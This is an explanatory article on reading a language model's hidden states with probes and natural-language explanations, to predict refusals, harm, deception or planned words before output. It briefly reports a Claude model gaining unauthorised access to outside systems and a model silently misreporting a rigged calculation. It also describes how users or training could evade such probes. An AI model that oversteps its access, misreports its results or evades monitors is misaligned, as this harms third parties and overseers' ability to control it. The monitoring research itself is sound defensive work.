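# Reading a language model's upcoming output to catch harm or deception before it is written

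## What does it mean to read an output before it is written?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to follow requests and to refuse some of them. While such a model processes a request, it computes many numbers that never appear in its answer, and some of these carry information about text it has not yet written. Researchers have used them to predict, before the model writes its first word, whether it will refuse, how long its answer will be and which option it will choose in a multiple-choice question. If these numbers could also be used to predict dangerous instructions or lies, a developer could stop an answer, or send it for review, before anyone received it.

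### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs. The software may pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random, weighted by the probabilities. This procedure doesn't require the model to represent the end of an answer while it produces the beginning, so researchers have to test whether it does.

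Within each round the computation passes through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, an architecture in which every token enters as a vector (a list of numbers) and each layer adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the step at layer ℓ in a form that simplifies to

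h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the vector at one position by itself. A hidden state is the vector the model holds for one token position after a given layer. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers each. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 2,800 hidden states. The model computes its next-token probabilities from just one of them, the final layer's hidden state at the last position.

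Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The model can compute a prompt's hidden states before it produces any of the answer. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes two phases of inference. A "prefill" phase processes the whole prompt in parallel and yields the first output token, and a "decode" phase then adds the remaining tokens one at a time. A monitor can therefore read the prompt's hidden states at the end of prefill, before the model computes the rest of the answer.

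The last prompt token is the natural place to read because it is the only prompt position whose hidden state can draw on the entire request. Ashok and May (2025) checked this on a set of multiple-choice questions in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. Predictions from the first quarter of a question's tokens were close to random. They improved steadily through the question, then sharply at the final tokens.

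If the software draws tokens at random, a reading taken before the answer can predict only how the model tends to respond. The prompt determines the probabilities of the possible answers, but the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and to compliance on the next.

### How a probe is trained

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden state, leaving the model unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for studying what a network's intermediate layers contribute. The same method can predict upcoming output with only a change of label. Ashok and May run a model on many prompts, store the hidden state at the last prompt token, and let the model finish each answer. They label each finished answer by what the model did, such as whether it refused or complied, or chose A or B,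 and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the stored state. Their main experiments used the state from layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and fewer than a thousand examples were often enough.

One of Ashok and May's questions asks whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or resorb it. The model writes an explanation before choosing, and by their reading the choice becomes clear in the text only around the word "reabsorption". The probe has to predict the choice at the colon that ends the prompt.

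A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and squeezes the resulting score into a probability:

score = w · h + b  
probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a toy hidden state has three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe for harmful answers has weights w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and constant b = −0.7. The probe's score is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 1.0, so its estimated probability of a harmful answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73.

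Fitting the probe means finding weights that give high probabilities to the examples with harmful answers and low ones to the rest. The usual penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the true label. For the toy answer, the penalty would be about 0.31 if the answer turned out harmful and about 1.31 if it turned out harmless, since the probe gave "harmless" a probability of only 0.27. The training program adjusts the weights in small steps until the average penalty over all the stored examples stops falling. Researchers then test the probe on prompts that were not used for fitting.

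A good test result shows that the hidden states contain information about the label, but not whether the model uses that information. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the label in the training examples. Barez and colleagues therefore consider probes suitable for early detection and triage, but not for judging a model's safety. A probe that relies on a correlation can still serve as an alarm as long as the correlation holds. But a probe that learned to detect words related to explosives, for example, might do well on its test set and then miss a request for help with fraud.

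### Scoring the alarms

The operator needs a threshold to turn a probability into an alarm. The toy state above raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) first decide what false alarm rate they will accept, say 5%. They then choose the lowest threshold at which no more than that share of the harmless responses in a validation set raise an alarm, and do not change it afterwards.

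Suppose a probe with a fixed threshold runs on 1,000 invented prompts, 100 of which lead to harmful answers.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless answer | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. Accuracy is 93.5%, which sounds better than it is, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 90% on the same prompts.

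AUROC does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. Unlike precision and F1, AUROC does not depend on the base rate, meaning how common harmful cases are in the traffic. F1 also depends on which class the researchers call positive.

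### Words, attributes and plans

People mean different things when they say a model's future output can be read. One is future-token decoding, which tries to recover the actual upcoming words. Pal and colleagues tried this with GPT-J. Given the text "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model's next token is "New", and they asked whether they could already recover the "York" that follows from the hidden state at "in".

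A response-attribute probe predicts a property of the whole upcoming answer, not its wording. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear probes on the model's hidden states for the prompt to predict the length of an answer, the number of reasoning steps, or the animal that would feature in a story. They included only attributes that the answer's first token does not already determine. Most proposed safety monitors are of this type, because an operator doesn't need an answer's exact words to know whether it will break the rules.

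Dong and colleagues call their result planning. Hanna and Ameisen object in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and that no one would call this a plan. They reserve "latent plan" for an internal representation that causes a later word or concept to appear and also shapes the text leading up to it. The best-known candidate comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhymed couplet, it represented the word "rabbit" before starting the line that would end with it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

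A monitor can be useful without detecting a plan, as long as its predictions are accurate. But a probe that detects a cause of the harmful answer would be more likely to keep working when the request is reworded than one that detects only the wording.

### When the reading happens

A pre-generation probe reads only the prompt's hidden states. Such a probe can predict refusals almost perfectly. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.992 to 0.996 on seven models for a linear readout of the last prompt token that predicts whether the greedy answer will be a refusal. Some of this accuracy may arise because refusals tend to begin the same way. On one set of harmful requests, 87 of the 91 refusals by the model Qwen2.5 opened with the same few words of apology, so predicting a refusal was close to predicting the next token.

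Many recent models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before the final answer, and a probe can read the model's hidden states during this reasoning. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used the hidden state at the end of each sentence of reasoning to predict whether the final answer to a harmful request would be safe. For one 7-billion-parameter model, their linear probe reached an F1 of 69 out of 100, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano, a language model that read the reasoning text, and 27 for guessing. They treated safe answers as the positive class, so the score measures how well the probe identifies refusals, which is slightly different from how well it catches harm. A warning at this stage comes before the answer, but the reasoning already written may contain harmful material.

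A probe can score each token of an answer as the model produces it. De Negri and colleagues define the onset as the first token of the failure and the lead as the distance between the first alarm and the onset. An alarm before the onset is a warning, while a later one only detects a failure that has already begun. AUROC computed over whole responses does not show whether an alarm came before or after the onset. In their case study of models that fall into endless repetition, every failing response ran to the length limit, and a rule that flagged responses for reaching the limit scored an almost perfect AUROC without ever giving a warning.

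The same probe may also measure different things at different times. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) examined six Qwen models from their reasoning into their answers. The harmfulness of the request could be decoded at every position sampled, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only where the answer began. A probe that detects a harmful request in the middle of the reasoning therefore provides information about the request, but perhaps little yet about the response.

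### What an early warning would add

The obvious alternative is to check finished text, which lets the checker see everything the model wrote. But this check can come too late to prevent harm, most clearly when the model acts as well as writes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations, which a review of test transcripts found only afterwards.

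An operator can sometimes prevent an action without predicting it. A model acts by writing a tool call, a command for other software to execute, and a monitor can intervene before the command runs. The classifier in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* does this. When it flags an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. An operator could likewise hold back a finished answer until a text classifier had passed it. A probe might let the operator intervene earlier, by resampling or redirecting an answer that has barely started, and avoid showing a user half of a harmful one. It might also detect lies that a check of the text would miss, because a competent lie reads like an honest answer but the model's hidden states may differ between the two.

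There are three reasons to doubt this. One is that the decision may form late. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a model after fine-tuning (further training) on harmful examples. For 68 requests, the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9, yet it produced harmful text for 52 of them. A probe that read the opening correctly would have passed most of these requests as safe.

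False alarms are another worry because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. At the 5% false-positive rate in the table, a million harmless requests would produce 50,000 false alarms.

A user who knows about the probe can also evade it by searching for phrasings that keep its score low but still get the harmful answer. Developers could cause the same failure by accident. If they train a model to set off fewer alarms, the training may remove the signal from the hidden states without changing the behaviour.

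## How far ahead can the coming answer be read?

How far ahead an answer can be read depends on how much detail one wants. Researchers can sometimes recover the exact words a few tokens ahead, though accuracy falls with distance. They can predict the subject of a paragraph or the length of an answer before the model has written any of it.

### The next few words

Pal and colleagues introduced the best-known method of future-token decoding, Future Lens, in 2023. In the Madison Square Garden example, GPT-J produces "York" from its final-layer hidden state at "New", and they tried to predict that state from the one at "in". They ran GPT-J on 100,000 positions from the Pile, the large text collection behind its training, stored the earlier and the later vector each time, and fitted a matrix W so that

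W · h(T, ℓ) ≈ h(T+1, final layer)

T is the position of "in", and ℓ is the layer they read. GPT-J's own output step then turns the predicted vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They fitted a separate matrix for each of the 28 layers and each distance, from the next token to the third token after that.

A linear map might miss information that the model itself could extract, so Pal and colleagues also used GPT-J as the decoder. In a method called activation patching, they copied the hidden state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let GPT-J continue. If the model then writes "New York City", the information must have come from the copied state, since the new prompt doesn't mention it. Stock prompts like this one did no better than the linear map, so Pal and colleagues trained a prompt instead.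 They left GPT-J unchanged and adjusted ten prompt vectors, which need not correspond to real words, to bring the probabilities after patching as close as possible to those in the original text.

The trained prompt predicted the token after the next with about 48% accuracy, the work's best-known result. This figure measures how often the prompt's top token matched the one GPT-J itself ranked first at that later position. Pal and colleagues tested it on 1,000 positions from the Pile, using only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The trained prompt did best at layer 14, where the linear maps reached about 25%. A baseline that used only counts of token pairs reached 20.1%.

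Accuracy also varied widely around the average, and was higher when GPT-J gave its next token a higher probability. When that probability was below 30%, the reading of the following token was right 26% of the time, compared with 95% when it was above 90%.

Results for the third and fourth tokens look better than they would in live use. On names that span several tokens, accuracy fell gradually, from 44% for the second token ahead to 42% for the third and 37% for the fourth. But the procedure supplies the real tokens in between. To predict "City", for example, it uses the words "New York" as well as the copied state. A monitor that ran before the model wrote anything would have to predict those words first, and its errors would add up.

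Short-range reading works much better when a model is about to write "a" or "an". The model has to choose between them before it writes the following word, and the right choice depends on that word's first sound. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, fitted Future Lens maps at the position just before the article in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In the best layers, the word after the article was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. The maps did much worse at randomly chosen positions in the same kind of text.

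Kim and Lee also checked whether the models use this forecast. They had already found a direction in the models' token vectors that separates words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound. It tracks sound, not spelling, so it groups "hour" with "apple" and "university" with "banana". They carried this direction back through the map to the position where the model picks the article, and moved the hidden state along it to the value typical of the other article. In the best layers, this flipped 84 to 90% of the choices. So a model can hold usable information about a word it has not reached, at least when the current token depends on that word. But the word is only one step beyond the next token, and Kim and Lee kept only examples where the article and the following word were each the model's top prediction.

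### Eight tokens ahead, and the forbidden-word filter

Most text has no such grammatical link. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested ordinary prose as a control for a study of rhyme. Ma and Rui had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters continue 1,200 passages from the Pile by greedy decoding, and trained linear probes to predict the token a given number of positions ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer of all three models did no better than always guessing the most frequent tokens.

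The probes may account for some of that limit. Ma and Rui trained them on 1,000 passages, or roughly 100,000 positions, while the models' vocabularies run from about 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Many tokens therefore never appeared as a training label, and a probe of this type cannot learn to predict a token missing from its training labels. The same kind of probe did far better on rhyming couplets, where the rhyme word came eight tokens later on average, so distance alone does not explain the limit. Still, these probes would miss a rare technical term in the middle of ordinary prose, and a list of forbidden words would consist largely of such terms.

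Suppose an operator wants to keep the name of a certain toxin from reaching users. Decoding the model's output three tokens ahead might catch the name, but with many errors. A simpler method is to show users each token three tokens late, so that an ordinary text filter can check the actual words first. At 50 tokens a second, this adds a delay of 0.06 seconds. Future-token decoding would be worthwhile only when looking so far ahead that an equivalent delay would be too long, and at that distance it loses most of its accuracy.

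Even a perfect forecast of the words would not solve the harder problem of detecting harm, because single words are a poor guide to it. Instructions for poisoning someone and a first-aid page on poisoning share much of their vocabulary, and a harmful answer can avoid every word on a list of flagged words.

### Subjects and other properties of the answer

Coarser information about the coming text can be read further ahead. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole next paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it, using Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. In one version, they copied the states from every layer into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the states to a text embedding, a vector that a separate model can turn back into sentences.

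A language model then compared each reconstruction with the paragraph Llama had written. With the linear map, 76% of reconstructions were at least in a related general domain, compared with 4% of texts Llama wrote from an empty prompt and 51% of those it wrote after seeing ten real tokens of the paragraph. Only 3% of the linear map's reconstructions shared details and some supporting facts with the paragraph, compared with 15% for the copied states. On a general measure of similarity, both methods scored about the same as text Llama wrote after seeing five real tokens of the paragraph.

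The subject of the coming text also appeared late. Pochinkov and colleagues read Gemma 2 9B's hidden states around the break between two paragraphs, using 20 pairs of topics. The text they recovered had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 just before the break, which rose to 0.48 at the break. The states apparently held little about the next paragraph until the model was about to start it. An attempt to recover an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt gave weaker results. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, and the details matched even minimally in only 24%.

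A broad property of an answer should be easier to predict than a particular word, because many wordings can share the same property. Suppose a model is about to refuse, and twenty words are equally likely at the eighth position of the refusal. The best possible guess at that word would be right 5% of the time, while a prediction that the model will refuse would always be right.

Dong and colleagues, whose probes the previous section introduced, tested six properties of this broad kind.

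| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer general requests | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve maths problems step by step | Number of steps |
| Story character | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals |
| Multiple choice | Explain briefly, then choose | Which of five options |
| Correctness | Analyse a hard question, then answer it | Right or wrong |
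| Factual stance | Discuss a statement, then agree or disagree | Whether the stance fitted the facts |

The probes had a single hidden layer, which generally needed only 8 to 32 units. Dong and colleagues balanced the classes, so random guessing would score 25% on the animals, 20% on the options and 50% on the last two tasks. The probes beat guessing on all four. For length and reasoning steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the true numbers in models fine-tuned for chat, and more weakly in their base models. The probes also beat the models' own estimates. When Dong and colleagues asked chat models to state the length of their answer before writing it, most of the estimates correlated only slightly with the real length.

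Dong and colleagues checked whether the probes had only learned the quirks of one prompt set by fitting them on one set and testing them on another, for example on school maths problems and then on harder competition problems. Accuracy dropped but stayed above guessing. That is encouraging for monitoring, since live traffic never matches the training prompts exactly. However, both sets required the same kind of answer in the same format. A change from essay questions to computer code, or from polite requests to hostile ones, would be a harder test.

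Dong and colleagues compared models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but only for length and story character. Larger models gave better predictions than smaller ones in the same family, but a larger model from one family did not reliably beat a smaller one from another. An operator would therefore have to test each model separately rather than infer a monitor's accuracy from the parameter count.

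They also followed two of the properties, story character and correctness, through the answer itself. The probes were accurate at the start, got worse in the middle and recovered towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a plan, then word-by-word writing, then a clearer view of the goal. The dip could also come from how they fitted the probes. They used states from the end of the prompt, and hidden states in the middle of an answer may look different even if they hold the same information. The recovery is less surprising, since by then the text already reveals much of the answer. Under either explanation, an operator who wants to keep monitoring during the answer should also fit the probe on states from the middle of answers.

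The best layer to monitor also depends on what is being predicted. GPT-J's next token was easiest to read in the last layer, but the tokens after it were easiest to read in the middle layers. Dong and colleagues found that length and reasoning steps were clearest in the middle layers, while story characters and multiple-choice answers were clearest in later ones. They found the last two properties in the table about equally clear in all but the first few layers.

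### Putting a hidden state into plain English

A probe can answer only the question that its labels pose. An investigator who doesn't know what to look for would prefer a description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a system at Anthropic that writes one. It adds two models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

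loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. The formula doesn't require the verbalizer's text to be readable English or to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues get readable text by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising the verbalizer when it drifts too far from that style. For three Claude models, the finished systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

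The system has recovered a planned word in at least one case. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ends the next line with "rabbit", and the explanation of the hidden state at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions into vectors with the reconstructor, then steered the model by adding the difference to its state at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some lines were garbled.

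This result shows less than it appears to, because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse" and the added vector may have made that word more likely everywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a second experiment, in which a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more frequent, even though the edit named no number. But they could not reproduce the underlying behaviour through the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the model's internal state affects the choice, but add that the edit would have the same effect whether that state held a belief about rewards, a memory of the instruction or a leaning towards one output.

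Broad properties of an answer show up in the explanations too. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer, so a monitor that relied on them would have had no advance warning.

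### Checking the explanations for invention

Explanations often contain false statements. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), includes an explanation that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that contained nothing like it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors stayed roughly flat throughout training, so longer training of the same sort is unlikely to remove them.

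Researchers check the claims in these explanations in several ways. They can compare claims about the prompt with the prompt itself. Claims about general themes are right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are right more often than claims that appear once. Researchers can also delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting a true claim worsens it more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. For anything important, they look for confirmation from a separate method, such as steering or a search of the training data.

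Claims about future output are harder to verify because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model and may be guessing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection, called text inversion: the verbalizer may work out the nearby text from the hidden state and rephrase it, without using anything else the hidden state contains. Many language models could guess "rabbit" from text that includes carrots and "grab it". One way around this is to use models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it, so that copying the text cannot reveal the word. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) did this with the open model Qwen3-8B, and some explanations named the secret word. That is good evidence that the explanations draw on the hidden state, but it could mislead a monitor trying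 to predict the answer, because the model has learned not to say the named word.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well explanations separate a true claim from a similar false one, using one publicly released system and its reconstructor in place of a human reader. The true explanation of a hidden state did better than explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It did better than a fluent alternative with one claim changed in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, where chance is 50%. The standard error is 6.7 points, which puts this result about one and a half standard errors above chance. A single claim may be all that matters for a safety monitor, since two explanations could differ only in whether they contain "the model is about to refuse" or "the model is about to comply".

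Bazzani and Mossing continued training for 50 more steps, using a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones, and the share of accurate claims in the explanations rose substantially. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the explanations became vague. Activation oracles are a related kind of reader that answers questions about hidden states. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that the most trustworthy confidence score for free-text answers comes from asking for twenty answers and measuring how much they agree. However, Karvonen and colleagues, whom Bazzani and Mossing cite, found that several methods that read hidden states, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

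### Which readout suits a monitor

A response-attribute probe is the best fit for routine monitoring, mainly because it needs far less compute than a verbalizer. A linear probe on GPT-J needs 4,096 multiplications and a sum for each hidden state it reads. A verbalizer is as large as the model under study and writes about 500 tokens per hidden state, so covering a 300-token answer would take about 150,000 tokens. Anthropic itself calls verbalizers impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

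The probe also produces a number, so an operator can set a threshold and know roughly how many false alarms to expect. Counting the errors in explanations requires a second model to grade them, and that model also makes mistakes. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp found that when an auditor can list the possible answers beforehand, the oracle should score each candidate directly. When the candidates are just "refuse" and "comply", an oracle used this way does the same job as a probe but takes far more compute.

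A probe can only detect problems that someone thought to label. No one would have trained a probe for unprompted Russian before the model started to write it. Explanations are better suited to finding such problems when someone has time to read a few dozen of them and check the promising ones by other means. A problem found this way can then become the label for a new probe.

Most of the evidence for probes still comes from predicting harmless properties. Dong and colleagues predicted lengths, animals and exam answers, and none of their six tasks involved a request that a model should refuse.

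## Is the probe reading a plan, or clues already in the text?

Suppose a probe reads the model's hidden state at the last token of a request and correctly predicts that the model will refuse. The model may already have a plan to refuse, which it will follow when it starts writing. Or the hidden state may contain something the model computed for another purpose, such as the subject of the request, that also helps predict the refusal. Or the request may contain the word "bomb", and a program that only counted words would have predicted the refusal just as well.

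A probe's accuracy can't show whether the probe is reading a plan, by-products of predicting the next word, or clues in the text, and it may be reading more than one of these. Researchers test for a plan by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes with it. They estimate how much of the accuracy comes from by-products by training models that have no incentive to prepare for later words. They measure how much comes from clues in the text by training a second classifier on the text alone.

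### What counts as a plan

Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a latent plan must cause the later word (forward planning) and shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning). Their main example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". If a model is going to write "accountant", it has to write "an" first. A representation of "accountant" that is already active at "is" and pushes the model towards "an" would meet both conditions.

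Backward planning is the harder condition to meet, because the representation of a future word must also shape the words leading up to it. A model processing "The capital of Texas" might represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and erasing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next even without that representation, so this example doesn't meet the condition.

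Hanna and Ameisen looked for plans using transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express the work of each MLP layer as a large set of features. Only a few features are active on any given text, and ideally each stands for a single concept. At the word "is", Hanna and Ameisen searched for features that stood for the expected noun, then changed their values. Setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Nearly all the effect was on "an", presumably because the models write "a" by default and need to look ahead only when "a" would be wrong.

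They ran this on five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest did as well on "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a". A second task began with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should write "is" because one dog remains. The smaller models could do the subtraction but did not prepare for the result when they chose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had some of the same noun features as the largest one, and boosting those features improved their choice of article, so Hanna and Ameisen describe these models' planning as nascent. A Spanish version of the task, which required "el" or "la", turned up few planning features in any model.

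The same test weakens the case for planning in one result from the previous section. Dong and colleagues had predicted which animal a model would add to a story, and had called this planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment and got similar accuracy on Llama-3 8B, the one model both teams used. They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and replaced the hidden states at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, with those from the other. If those states held the plan, the model should have switched animals. Every model tested switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original.

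The patching result shows that the state at the last token, where the probe gets its reading, mostly doesn't determine the animal. It doesn't rule out that something in the prompt fixes the animal early, because the patch left the earlier prompt tokens alone and the model could still have worked out its original choice from them. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the words before the animal rarely prepare for it. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but plenty of other animals are small and curious.

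A similar definition comes from Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, who turned it into a procedure for ordinary tasks. It has two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** when the model's output step is applied to the feature by itself, the later token must be among the top few results.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature from the hidden state must change the next token, change at least one token between that and the later one, and remove the later token from the output.

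Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes a later token but has an effect only just before the model writes that token. They applied the procedure to 60 short programming problems that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, could solve. They classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. It wrote a comma after the list's name because it was going to specify element "1". When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

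The results for the other 36 problems were inconclusive. In some cases, the later token already appeared in the prompt, so the feature might only have been tracking its presence there. In others, steering turned the output into gibberish, which would remove almost any later token.

The procedure currently can't be used as a live monitor, because it needs the finished output to know which later tokens to look for. It could also miss a plan that matters for safety. A model that plans to end a helpful-looking answer with a false statement might write the same next token with or without that plan, in which case the plan would fail the test for precursor influence.

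### Rhymes at the line break

Rhyming couplets are a better test of long-range planning, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme and is several words away. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best evidence for a plan, Anthropic's "rabbit" experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the end of the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the ending of the second line from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed to fit the new ending, so the result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

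Other models can write a rhyme without doing this. Given the same first line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues checked each step of that line and found nothing that met both their criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when the model combined clues about the sound with clues about compulsion, such as "had to".

Hanna and Ameisen found much the same in Qwen-3. The rhyme has little influence on how the larger models start the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. When they replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a fairly strong effect, given that the best of these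 models originally rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had, so this is forward planning with little sign of backward planning.

Ma and Rui made the most direct comparison of what a probe can read with what a model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Each model completed 1,200 couplets. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break and, for comparison, trained the same kind of probe on the first token of the second line. If information about the rhyme only built up as the text went on, the probes at the later position should have predicted the rhyme word at least as well.

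In the largest model of each family, the line break was clearly better. The advantage grew with size in Gemma-3, from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, it was too small to distinguish from zero. From the probes alone, one would conclude that large models from all three families choose a rhyme before they start the line.

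Ma and Rui then used activation patching. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on the "fear" version, copied one hidden state into the "fright" run, and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". When they copied the state at the line break, one layer at a time, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme most often at layer 33 of 62, in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was close to zero at every layer.

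They also replaced all the layers at once, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table shows how often four of the models switched rhyme.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models got above 7% at the line break. Most of them, like the first three in the table, depend on the last word of the first line and attend to it when they produce the rhyme. A probe can still read information about the rhyme at the line break, but replacing that information makes no difference. Ma and Rui suggest that this may be passive accumulation, in which the line break attends to the word before it and picks up information that no later step uses.

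The difference in Gemma-3-27B traces to five attention heads, small units within the attention layers that each have their own pattern for drawing information from earlier text. These heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break around layers 28 to 30. Replacing only what they carried gave a switch rate of 57%, about 90% of the full effect. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

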